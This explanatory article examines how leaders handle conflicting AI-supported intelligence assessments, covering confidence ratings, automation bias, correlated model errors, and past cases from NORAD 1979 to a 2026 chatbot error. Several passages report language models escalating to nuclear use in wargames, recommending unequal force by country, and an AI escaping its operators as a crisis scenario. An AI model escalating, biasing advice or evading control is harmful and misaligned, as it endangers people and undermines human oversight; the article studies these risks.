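# Crisis exercises with conflicting AI intelligence assessments: how leaders respond when automated analyses disagree

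## What is a crisis exercise with conflicting AI assessments?

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal of an emergency. Organisers invent a situation, reveal it to officials or officers in stages, and watch what they decide. In an exercise with conflicting AI assessments, the information given to these players includes contradictory intelligence judgements that a machine-learning system or a language model helped to produce. The organisers want to see which judgements the players believe, what else they ask for, and what they order while the contradiction remains unresolved.

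In one possible scenario, three armoured brigades are moving towards a neighbour's border, and at 14:00 the neighbour's defence minister receives two conflicting papers. According to the first, the brigades will cross within two days. An image-recognition model has found field hospitals and fuel dumps behind them. According to the second, this is an annual manoeuvre. A language model has found last year's unit names and timetable in intercepted radio traffic. The minister has until 15:00 to decide whether to put the army on alert. An alert might deter an attack, but if the brigades are only drilling, it might start a confrontation. The organisers settled the scenario's ground truth (what is actually happening) in advance, so they know which paper is right, but the minister does not.

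### How an assessment reaches a leader

Leaders cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they delegate. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article the CIA published under a counterintelligence analyst's pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating to a service the work of both gathering information and making sense of it.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, describes four stages of the delegated work in Britain. The first is tasking, in which the minister's office asks whether the neighbouring state means to attack. During collection, the agencies take photographs, intercept communications and recruit sources. All-source analysts, who combine every kind of reporting, then weigh the results and write a judgement. The last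 stage is dissemination, when the judgement goes to the decision-maker, the official or leader who will act on it. In practice the stages overlap and staff move back and forth between them.

AI can support the collection or analysis of intelligence. In collection, software can translate speech, identify a speaker, recognise a vehicle in a photograph, or filter a mass of intercepts down to what a person has time to read. In analysis, a language model can summarise long reporting, compare a source's claims with other material, or point out anomalies. One official told Hughes and colleagues that a future system might also select and summarise intelligence for a particular reader, which would extend AI's use to dissemination. The term "AI-supported assessment" therefore covers both a paper by a human analyst who relied on machine translation and a report that no human wrote.

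When these uses are combined, one model's output may become another's input, and Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can then accumulate or interact in unforeseen ways. Assessments also lose technical detail as they pass from analysts to ministers. An analyst may have error rates and some account of the training data, while the minister gets a few words about uncertainty. The officials in the British study mostly thought that a finished paper need only disclose that AI was used, because the analysts who produce it remain responsible for weighing the limits of their tools.

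That rule is sensible when a minister has one paper, but it works badly when she has two that contradict each other. She then wants details that nobody expected her to need, such as whether both papers rely on the same images or the same model.

Two such papers could reach the minister even though all-source analysts are there to reconcile sources. An hour may be too short to reconcile them. The papers may come from two departments or from an ally, or the minister's own staff may have put the raw reporting through a chatbot. Some contradictions could be deliberate, since one official in the British study suggested having one AI system challenge another's output to produce competing insights.

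### Likelihood and confidence

An assessment contains two separate statements about uncertainty, which readers easily confuse. Likelihood is how probable the judgement is, while analytic confidence is how sound the evidence and reasoning behind it are. British analysts express likelihood with the Probability Yardstick and confidence with the Analytical Confidence Rating.

Suppose the drill paper reads, "The brigades are likely to be on exercise. We have low confidence in this judgement," where "likely" means about 70 percent. Confidence is low because the judgement rests on one stream of radio traffic, which the other side may be staging, and because cloud has hidden the railheads for two days. Low confidence means the estimate could change a lot when the next report comes in, not that it should be moved closer to 50 percent. One clear photograph of ammunition trains might lower it to 20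 percent. By contrast, anyone can put the chance of heads in a coin toss at 50 percent with very high confidence, because further study of the coin will not change the number.

A minister with an hour to decide can use the confidence level to judge whether to wait for more evidence. If a judgement of 70 percent comes with high confidence, it is unlikely to improve much, so she gains little by waiting. If confidence is low, the best use of the first twenty minutes may be to send for the photograph.

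AI adds another number, which can be mistaken for a measure of likelihood or of analytic confidence but is neither. An image classifier may attach a score of 0.92 to the label "attack preparation". That score is based on patterns in the training data, and it can be high for bad reasons. Hughes and colleagues describe a loop in which a biased model leads to the collection of more data with the same bias and then assigns its own predictions higher scores. They propose that analysts reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". Analysts would use that rating to help them choose the likelihood term and write the confidence statement, and the minister would not see the original score.

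### Trusting a machine too much or too little

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an analysis or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of cadets at the US military academy at West Point, defines two ways that users of these systems can go wrong.

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the user acts on a false output. For example, an image model labels a field kitchen as a field hospital, and the minister declares an alert because of it. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, ammunition trains are arriving, but no system has flagged them and nobody on the minister's staff thinks to look. Errors of omission are harder to catch in an exercise because there is no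 action to observe. Organisers will see one only if they have planted a sign of danger that the software misses and an attentive player could find.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output in favour of human judgement when the machine deserves more trust. For example, a minister might dismiss a paper that concludes the activity is a drill because "a chatbot wrote it", even though the same tool correctly identified the last nine drills.

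Kahn and colleagues argue that someone with strong automation bias cannot also be averse to the algorithm, but that someone without the bias need not be averse to it and may trust the system as much as is warranted. This reasoning holds for a person using one system, but not for a person using two that disagree. The minister can then trust one too much and the other too little at the same time, accepting the attack paper uncritically and dismissing the drill paper unread.

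An observer cannot tell from the minister's choice alone which of the two faults she has committed, if either. The observer also needs to know how often each system had been right before and how much of that record she knew. If she backs the system with the better record and it turns out to be wrong, she has been unlucky and has committed neither fault.

The order in which assessments arrive can also make leaders' responses harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues illustrate anchoring, the habit of relying too heavily on whatever one learns first, with an early AI-enriched report that predicts an imminent attack. The report keeps influencing how decision-makers see the threat even after human analysts have rated the risk lower. If the attack paper arrives ten minutes before the drill paper, a minister who sides with it may trust image recognition, or may just have read that paper first.

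### Tabletop exercises and wargames

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an unfolding situation, the participants discuss how they would respond, and the discussion moves on to the next planned event. An inject is a piece of information that the organisers release at a planned moment, such as the two papers at 14:00. In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next. If the minister calls the alert, the team playing the neighbouring state learns of it and moves its own forces, and by 16:00 she is dealing with the consequences.

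In a tabletop exercise, ten groups can receive the same two assessments at the same minute, which makes their answers easy to compare, but those answers don't change what happens next. In a wargame, decisions have consequences. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that this arguably makes a wargame more realistic than a survey. However, groups that choose differently at 15:00 soon face different crises, so a researcher can no longer compare their later choices directly.

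Exercises also differ in purpose. Panda and Reddie distinguish wargames that educate and train people from analytical games, which answer a question. They further divide analytical games into exploratory games, which investigate an unfamiliar problem, and games that organisers run many times to draw inferences. The same division makes sense for tabletop exercises. If a minister ignores a confidence statement, a trainer should stop and point it out, but a researcher should not intervene, because her response is the finding. One event can hardly serve both purposes, so a training day with contradictory AI papers is weak evidence about how leaders behave in general.

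Panda and Reddie put as much weight on how and why players decide as on what they decide. One of their example questions for a wargame is which sources of intelligence a player discounts during a round. They regard the debrief, in which players go back over their reasoning, as essential for learning this. When assessments conflict, the debrief seems indispensable. Two ministers may both hold off on the alert, one because she judged the drill paper sounder and the other because she gave up on both papers and telephoned an ambassador.

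### Adviser, player or cause

AI turns up in crisis exercises in three quite different roles, and results from one do not carry over to another without an argument.

In the minister's case, the AI is an adviser. Humans make the decisions, partly using AI-supported assessments, and the exercise produces evidence about the humans. Hughes and colleagues ran an exercise of this type, a tabletop on election security with 16 senior British officials. However, no published exercise appears to have deliberately varied the disagreement between several AI assessments. The evidence about leaders in the minister's position is therefore indirect and comes from real crises, experiments on conflicting advice, and studies of automation bias.

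AI can also stand in for human players. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three frontier language models play nuclear crises against each other in 21 match-ups. According to Panda and Reddie's summary, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. Panda and Reddie praise the design but object to treating the results as a forecast of human crises, because they see wargames as a method for studying human judgement and think a game between language models only produces data about the models.

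The objection is sound, but the games are still relevant to the adviser in one way. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate partly because they learned from strategic writing that covers threats and resolve much more than de-escalation. If so, a model that drafts assessments for a minister may also favor escalation. Payne's games cannot establish that, since playing a side and describing a situation are different tasks, but the possibility is a reason to test for bias in any system that supplies papers to a real exercise.

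Finally, AI can cause the crisis, as when an autonomous system escapes its operators' control or a rival state announces an AI breakthrough. Players in such an exercise may have no AI advice at all. The distinction between AI as adviser and AI as cause is not always clear, because bad advice can also cause a crisis. It nearly did in spring 2026, when, according to CNN's account in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo and US forces prepared to board.

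### How widely services use such tools

The minister is invented, but intelligence services already have the technology to produce her papers. The CIA and Britain's MI6 were using AI in some form by 2024. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had produced its first intelligence report written without human involvement, and he expected "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The assistants are meant to help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, and the agency tested 300 AI projects in a year. Ellis insisted that humans would still make the important decisions. Under that arrangement, a human has to choose when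 two AI systems produce conflicting assessments.

The US armed forces have moved faster, measured by number of users. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, opened in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's count of 1.7 million users among some 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom seem to use generative AI nearly every day. Before the current administration took office, the figure was roughly 80,000. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher number only a day later, so the two officials were presumably counting different things. Neither count shows how many people use the portal for intelligence, and the Pentagon introduced it for back-office functions and other tasks. More relevant here, the portal offers Gemini,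 Grok and ChatGPT side by side, so an analyst can ask all three the same question and get three answers. The Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which hold the intelligence.

More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop. Maven combines computer vision with other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. They also write that US Central Command reportedly used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that once took hours or days. Ukraine consolidates battlefield sensor data with systems such as Delta and Kropyva, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. However,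 Kahn and colleagues say that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development.

The Hindustan Times, citing CNN, reports that different parts of the US government use different AI systems under different rules. Officials familiar with the systems said there is no single standard for verifying their output.

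## Why do AI assessments disagree, and what does their agreement or disagreement tell a leader?

One AI-supported assessment may predict that brigades will attack while another predicts a drill. Sometimes they disagree because the evidence is unclear. They can also disagree because the systems were given different evidence, because people set them up differently, or because one system happened to produce an unusual answer. A minister who attributes every disagreement to unclear evidence may mistake an effect of the software for information about the brigades.

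### Different sources and different models

The attack paper relies on photographs and the drill paper on radio traffic. This kind of contradiction is the most useful to a leader because each paper has evidence the other lacks. The two may even be compatible, since an army can take field hospitals on an exercise and can also use an exercise as cover for an invasion. The minister needs an analyst to consider both sets of evidence together and ask how likely the field hospitals would be if this were a drill, and how likely last year's timetable would be if it were not.

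Models can also respond differently to identical facts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) measured this for seven language models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 400 scenarios, a hundred each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and gave each one two or three responses to choose from. When an escalation scenario had three responses, the mildest avoided force, the middle one was a threat, a show of force or a cyber operation, and the strongest used force. The researchers then put different countries into the same scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions.

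Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models treated countries differently to some degree and often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

The benchmark has no correct answers, as Jensen and colleagues stress, so the more escalatory models were not necessarily less accurate. The questions also asked what a state should do, whereas an assessment describes what is happening, and a model that favours force may be no quicker to detect a coming attack. Developers have since replaced all seven models with newer ones. The result still shows that the choice of model can change the answer given the same facts. Departments that buy from different suppliers should therefore expect some contradictions that have nothing to do with the adversary.

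### Different wording and different runs

A single model can give different answers to the same question, because a language model usually picks each next word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested how much the answers vary in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They described a fictional US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait to five models and asked each to recommend a course of action to the president. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times in its own words, and the researchers compared all 190 pairs of answers. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times per model.

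They scored each pair from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores in between, they first altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and rearranging sentences produced 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible produced 0.37. They took any score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differed in meaning.

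All five models' answers varied well beyond what rephrasing alone would explain. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini least. Lowering the temperature from the usual 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the variation in the OpenAI models, but not to the level that rephrasing alone would produce.

Wording also affected the answers. The researchers gave the OpenAI models 20 versions of the prompt that all meant the same thing, with the temperature set to zero to remove most of the randomness. For most models, the answers varied about as much as answers to one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.2. When the researchers instead changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role, the answers mostly varied about as much as they would at 0.6 or 0.8. Two officials who ask the same model the same question in different words can therefore get different assessments.

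These scores measure how much answers differ, not whether they contradict each other. For example, a president could have carried out most of both answers in a GPT-4 pair that scored 0.73. Both included sending the president to the United Nations and calling for talks with the other side. One added withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and holding back further troops, while the other added spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons.

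The open-ended task also allowed many different responses. Inconsistency scores fell when the prompt asked for a response to one specific incident, and Shrivastava and colleagues suspect this was because fewer responses made sense. A question such as "Will the brigades cross within two days?" allows even fewer answers, so the 2024 scores probably overstate how often a model would reverse itself on it. The study covers only one type of crisis, and four of its five models came from the same company.

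Random variation is at least easy to detect, because the minister's staff can run the question again. If 11 of 20 runs return "drill" and nine return "attack", the answer in the single paper on her desk was close to a coin toss. Other researchers use this kind of variation to catch invented answers, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it has less information. But even if all 20 runs return "drill", the answer can still be wrong, because the model may have misread the same intercept each time.

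### Alarm thresholds and base rates

Many warning systems calculate a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the army and the foreign ministry run the same software on the same photograph, and it gives a score of 0.6. The army has set its threshold at 0.5 and receives an alarm, while the foreign ministry has set its threshold at 0.7 and receives an all-clear. Both settings can be sensible. A low threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, which may suit the army because it would have to fight unprepared if an attack were missed. A higher threshold may suit the foreign ministry, which would have to apologise to the neighbouring country after a false alarm. A minister who asks for both scores will see that they are the same.

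Systems or analysts may also start from different estimates of the base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases. Suppose three analysts agree that a pattern in the photographs is nine times as likely before an attack as before a drill. The analyst who thinks 10 percent of such troop movements end in an attack should now put the chance of an attack at 50 percent. The one who starts from 1 percent should put it at about 8 percent, and the one who starts from 30 percent at about 79 percent.

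These analysts have all read the photographs correctly, but they disagree about which past cases resemble this one. One may have counted every spring manoeuvre of the past decade, and another only those that took place during a border dispute. Sharper copies of the same photographs would not settle the disagreement.

### What two reports are worth together

The same reasoning gives an exact answer to the minister's problem if someone knows how often each system errs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comparable troop movements come before an attack and the other 900 are drills. A warning system detects 90 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the drills. It sounds 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so a single alarm means a 50 percent chance of attack. A single all-clear means a chance of about 1 percent, because the system misses 10 attacks and correctly passes 810 drills.

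A leader might also have a report from a second system. The two systems are independent here if a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to be wrong on the same case. The table shows how many of the 1,000 cases would produce each combination of reports.

| What the systems report | Attacks that fit | Drills that fit | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms from independent systems | 81 | 9 | 90% |
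| Two alarms from copies of one system | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| An alarm and an all-clear from independent, equally good systems | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| An alarm, and an all-clear from an independent system that detects only 60% of attacks | 36 | 81 | 31% |

A second alarm from an independent system raises the chance that the threat is real from 50 to 90 percent, but one from a copy of the first system leaves it at 50 percent, even if it comes in a separate, official-looking report.

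When equally good systems contradict each other, their reports cancel out and the minister's estimate returns to the 10 percent she started with. She can still use that estimate to decide whether an alert is justified, even if it feels like knowing nothing. The last line of the table shows why she should also ask how many attacks the system giving the all-clear misses. If it misses four in ten, its all-clear is weak evidence, and she should still give the other system's alarm much of the weight it would have had alone.

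Averaging the two systems' probabilities would overstate the risk of an attack. The first reports 50 percent and the second about 1 percent, so the average is about 26 percent, but the correct answer is 10 percent. Before any report, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9. The alarm multiplies them by nine, to 1 to 1, and the all-clear divides them by nine, to 1 to 81. The two reports are equally strong and cancel out, but the average is too high because the rise from 10 to 50 percent is much larger in percentage points than the fall from 10 to 1. If the minister had resolved to call an alert at 20 percent, averaging would have put the army on alert even though the correct probability was below that threshold. Averaging works better when both numbers are noisy readings of the same evidence, as with two runs of one model.

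Combining estimates properly is therefore harder than it looks, which matters to the dispute over whether leaders should receive a single number. In spring 2011, American estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that one can always condense such a range into a single, clearer estimate.

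Yarhi-Milo (2026) takes the opposite side in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* She imagines an AI system that merges the advisers' views into a figure of 63.7 percent. According to HeadTopics' summary of her article, *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, she objects that such a number hides which indicators the advisers believed and which they dismissed. Both sides can be right, because one figure may be enough for deciding whether to act now, but a leader cannot tell from it how much the estimate would change if two advisers turned out to have relied on the same informant.

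Most pairs of real systems are only partly independent. Suppose the second system copies the first in half of all cases and works independently in the rest. Two alarms then mean a 63 percent chance of attack, which is closer to the 50 percent for copies than to the 90 percent for independent systems. If the second system copies in a fifth of cases, the chance is 77 percent.

When two equally good systems contradict each other, the chance of an attack is still 10 percent, however often one copies the other, as long as the copying is equally common before attacks and before drills. Shared origins therefore make agreement weaker evidence and disagreement rarer, but they don't change the chance of an attack when the systems disagree. With these error rates, independent systems should contradict each other in 18 percent of cases. That falls to 9 percent if one copies the other half the time, and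 to zero if it always does. A service whose two systems have not disagreed for a year should check whether they are really independent.

The error rates are the weak point of the calculation. No service has a hundred recent attacks on which to test its software, so the 90 percent and 10 percent figures would have to come from exercises, old cases or easier tasks. They could be badly wrong for the current crisis.

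### How often models make the same mistake

Two systems have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this using two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. Two models agree whenever both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

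On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, where random choice among three wrong answers would have given 33 percent. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. The most extreme pair was a Google model and a model from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

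Common origins explain part of the pattern. On the larger leaderboard, two unrelated models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 40 percent of the time. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using another measure in the same year, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better models make fewer mistakes, so their agreement is still right more often. But a leader has less reason to expect one leading model to catch another's errors than the different company names suggest.

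The minister cannot use these percentages directly, because on a question with only two answers, attack or drill, two systems that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. The minister needs to know how often both are wrong together, which is a different quantity.

Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. Models can all choose the same plausible wrong option, and a mistake in the answer key would make the best models agree on an answer that is marked wrong. In intelligence, an adversary's staged radio traffic is like the plausible wrong option, because it may fool systems that have nothing in common except that they analyzed the same traffic.

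Kim and colleagues also had the most accurate model from each provider or architecture mark other models' answers, then compared its marks with the true answers. Each marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would also have made, and the effect was strongest for models from its own family. This is a problem for one official's proposal in the British study to have one AI system challenge another's output, because the challenger would miss any mistakes the two systems share.

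In a hiring simulation in the same paper, each of 20 firms picked a language model at random, used it to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably weak, so shared error accounts for only part of the gap. The equivalent for an intelligence service would be 20 desks, using a variety of models, all failing to flag the same sign of attack.

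### When agencies agree because they share a model

Yarhi-Milo applies this worry to governments. According to HeadTopics, she expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services to rely on the same foundation models, the large general-purpose models that organisations adapt for particular uses. Those models draw on overlapping data. The agencies' assessments may then agree, and a president may mistake this for confirmation. She calls this synthetic consensus. With the numbers used above, the president would put the chance of attack at 90 percent when the evidence supported only 50.

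Her article warns about what is likely to happen, and HeadTopics reports no measurements from it. Its first premise, that the agencies will use the same models, is only partly true so far. The Pentagon's portal already offers models from three companies. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* also lists an agreement with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May 2026.

But tools with different names may run on the same model. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly rebranded copies of commercial ones. Tools within a single agency are even more likely to share a model, since the CIA plans to build AI assistants into all of its analytic platforms.

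However, a weaker version of that premise is enough for the argument. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same errors, and that models with the same developer or architecture do so more often. Buying from several suppliers should therefore reduce false agreement but not eliminate it.

Agencies can also produce false agreement when their AI assistants don't share a model. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case that begins with an invented missile strike in a military exercise. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. In the process, the label "exercise" is lost. An officer now has three consistent reports of a strike that never happened, and they would be just as wrong if three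 rival companies had built the assistants. Only provenance, the record of which sources, models and people produced each report, would show that all three reports go back to the same event.

A leader can cause the same problem by the way she words a question. Yarhi-Milo notes that users' own beliefs shape the questions they ask AI systems. If the minister's office asks every department for signs that the neighbour is preparing to attack, each department's model will search for such signs, and most will find some. The minister then receives five papers that agree with one another and with the suspicion behind her request.

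There is still a good case for using several models. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), an American think tank, proposes a strategic warning system in which analysts treat model outputs as data points to compare and triangulate, not as finished intelligence. Developers would keep retraining the models and adjusting the weight each one gets.

This helps when the systems really differ. If the minister calls an alert whenever either of two independent systems sounds an alarm, she catches 99 percent of attacks instead of 90, but she also reacts to 19 percent of drills. If she waits for both alarms, she catches 81 percent of attacks and reacts to only 1 percent of drills. With two copies of the same system, both rules give the same results as using one system alone. Weighting the models is the harder part of the proposal, because a model earns a higher weight by predicting events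 correctly, and wars are too rare to test many predictions.

So synthetic consensus is a reason not to rely on how many papers agree, but consulting several models can still be useful. How much a second paper adds depends on how it differs from the first. If every system reads the same staged radio traffic, a third language model adds little, whereas a photograph of the railheads could change the estimate completely. A human analyst may also add more than another model. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. Judging whether three brigades are about to attack is a different task, but it also requires someone to think of an explanation that the other papers left out.

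## How have leaders handled conflicting or false assessments in real crises?

Leaders and commanders have had to act on assessments that were false or contradicted one another. In 1979 American command centres received a false warning of a missile attack. In 1988 a US warship mistook an airliner for a fighter. In 2011 President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house. In 2026 US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error. These cases were not experiments, so nobody changed one condition while holding the others constant. Only the 2026 case involved a language model, although people in the 1979 and 1988 cases also relied on computers to process sensor data.

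### The false missile warning of 1979

On 9 November 1979, a display at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. A test scenario had got into the live warning system at Cheyenne Mountain, which automatically sent the alarm to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error to President Carter later that month in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

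The staff at NORAD could not tell at once that the warning was false, and they started the procedures for responding to a mass raid. But officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. Within 60 seconds they noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had registered no launches and the radars had detected no missiles. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time.

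The Pentagon's duty commander convened a Threat Assessment Conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. Officials decided they did not need the next level, the Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president. Carter's staff resolved the contradiction between the display and the sensors before it could reach him, so the case is better evidence about warning staffs than about leaders.

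The check worked partly because NORAD's display was supposed to summarise what the sensors detected, so if it showed missiles when the working sensors showed none, the fault had to be in the display. This differs from a disagreement between two analysts, which can happen without either having made a mistake. The lack of detections was also strong evidence against an attack because satellites and radars together were unlikely to miss 200 missiles. The minister's staff could check the drill paper in the same way by reading some of the intercepts that the language model summarised.

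Brown told Carter that the system corrects errors before they cascade dangerously. He was responsible for that system and attached talking points for Congress, the press and allies, so he had a reason to be reassuring. Other accounts are less reassuring. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way, though that may include the time it took to reach a later, more formal judgement. Brown acknowledged that air defence fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, but he wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes, however, that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

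The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives a more alarming account of how close the warning came to Carter. In this version, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, receives a call at night saying that a Soviet attack is under way, and he is about to phone the president when he learns that the warning is false. Brown's memo contains nothing about such a call. If the call did happen that night, Carter was moments away from hearing the alarm without the evidence against it.

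The warning was also easier to doubt because tensions with the Soviet Union were low. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes some scepticism from the start. In a severe crisis, officers would already have thought an attack more likely, and the same display would have been more convincing.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

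The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft correctly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, the screens clearly showed an aircraft climbing inside a civilian air corridor at an airliner's speed. The crew told Rogers that it was descending at a fighter's speed. They also reported the wrong transponder signal, the automatic radio reply by which an aircraft identifies itself. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the ship's data tapes show the airliner sending the same "Mode III" code throughout, but crew members reported a "Mode II" code associated with Iranian F-14s.

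The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Navy investigators found the crew had misinterpreted the data. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* similarly reports that overwrought sailors misread the radar and passed faulty information to Rogers. If he had heard only a false account of the computer's output, he could hardly have overruled the computer. The case resembles algorithm aversion because the humans acted against a machine that was right, but an averse user knows the machine's output and rejects it.

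The reported F-14 code came early, at the first alerted contact, and the later misreadings were all consistent with it, as would be expected from anchoring. Stress could also explain the mistakes, since the crew was in a gun battle and had only minutes to decide. The record of one event is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Rogers also seems to have treated the aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Under that rule, a commander who hears no contradiction will fire. Another American ship, USS Sides, did judge the aircraft non-hostile, but only seconds before the launch, too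 late to help Rogers much.

The false version then went further up the chain of command. Crowe initially announced that the plane had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it had been climbing at 10,000 feet, at 400 to 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). Fogarty submitted his findings on 28 July and the defense secretary approved them on 19 August, so the correction came almost seven weeks after the ship had recorded the correct data (Fogarty, 1988, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*).

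### The compound in Abbottabad, 2011

In the debate over Abbottabad, intelligence analysts and officials disagreed about whether bin Laden was in the compound, and President Obama heard the full range of their views. According to books by Peter Bergen and Mark Bowden, cited in a WUSF (2014) radio interview with Friedman, the CIA's lead analyst put the chance at 90 or 95 percent, the agency's deputy director at 60, and other analysts at 40. Bob Woodward's account, quoted in emptywheel's *Obama took big risk in deciding to go after bin Laden* (2011), puts several assessments at 60 to 80 percent and that of Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, at about 40.

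The reports and meetings continued through the spring but produced no agreement. Obama ordered the raid anyway, and only the raid settled the question. A week later he described the decision on television as "a 55-45 situation".

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument for a single estimate implies that the spread between assessments should not affect a decision that a leader must make at once. Suppose a successful raid gains one point and a raid on the wrong house loses one point. Two advisers whom the president trusts equally put the probability of success at 40 and 90 percent, so he should act on the average, 65 percent. The raid would then succeed in 65 cases out of 100 and fail in 35, for an average gain of 0.3 points, the same as if both advisers had said 65 percent.

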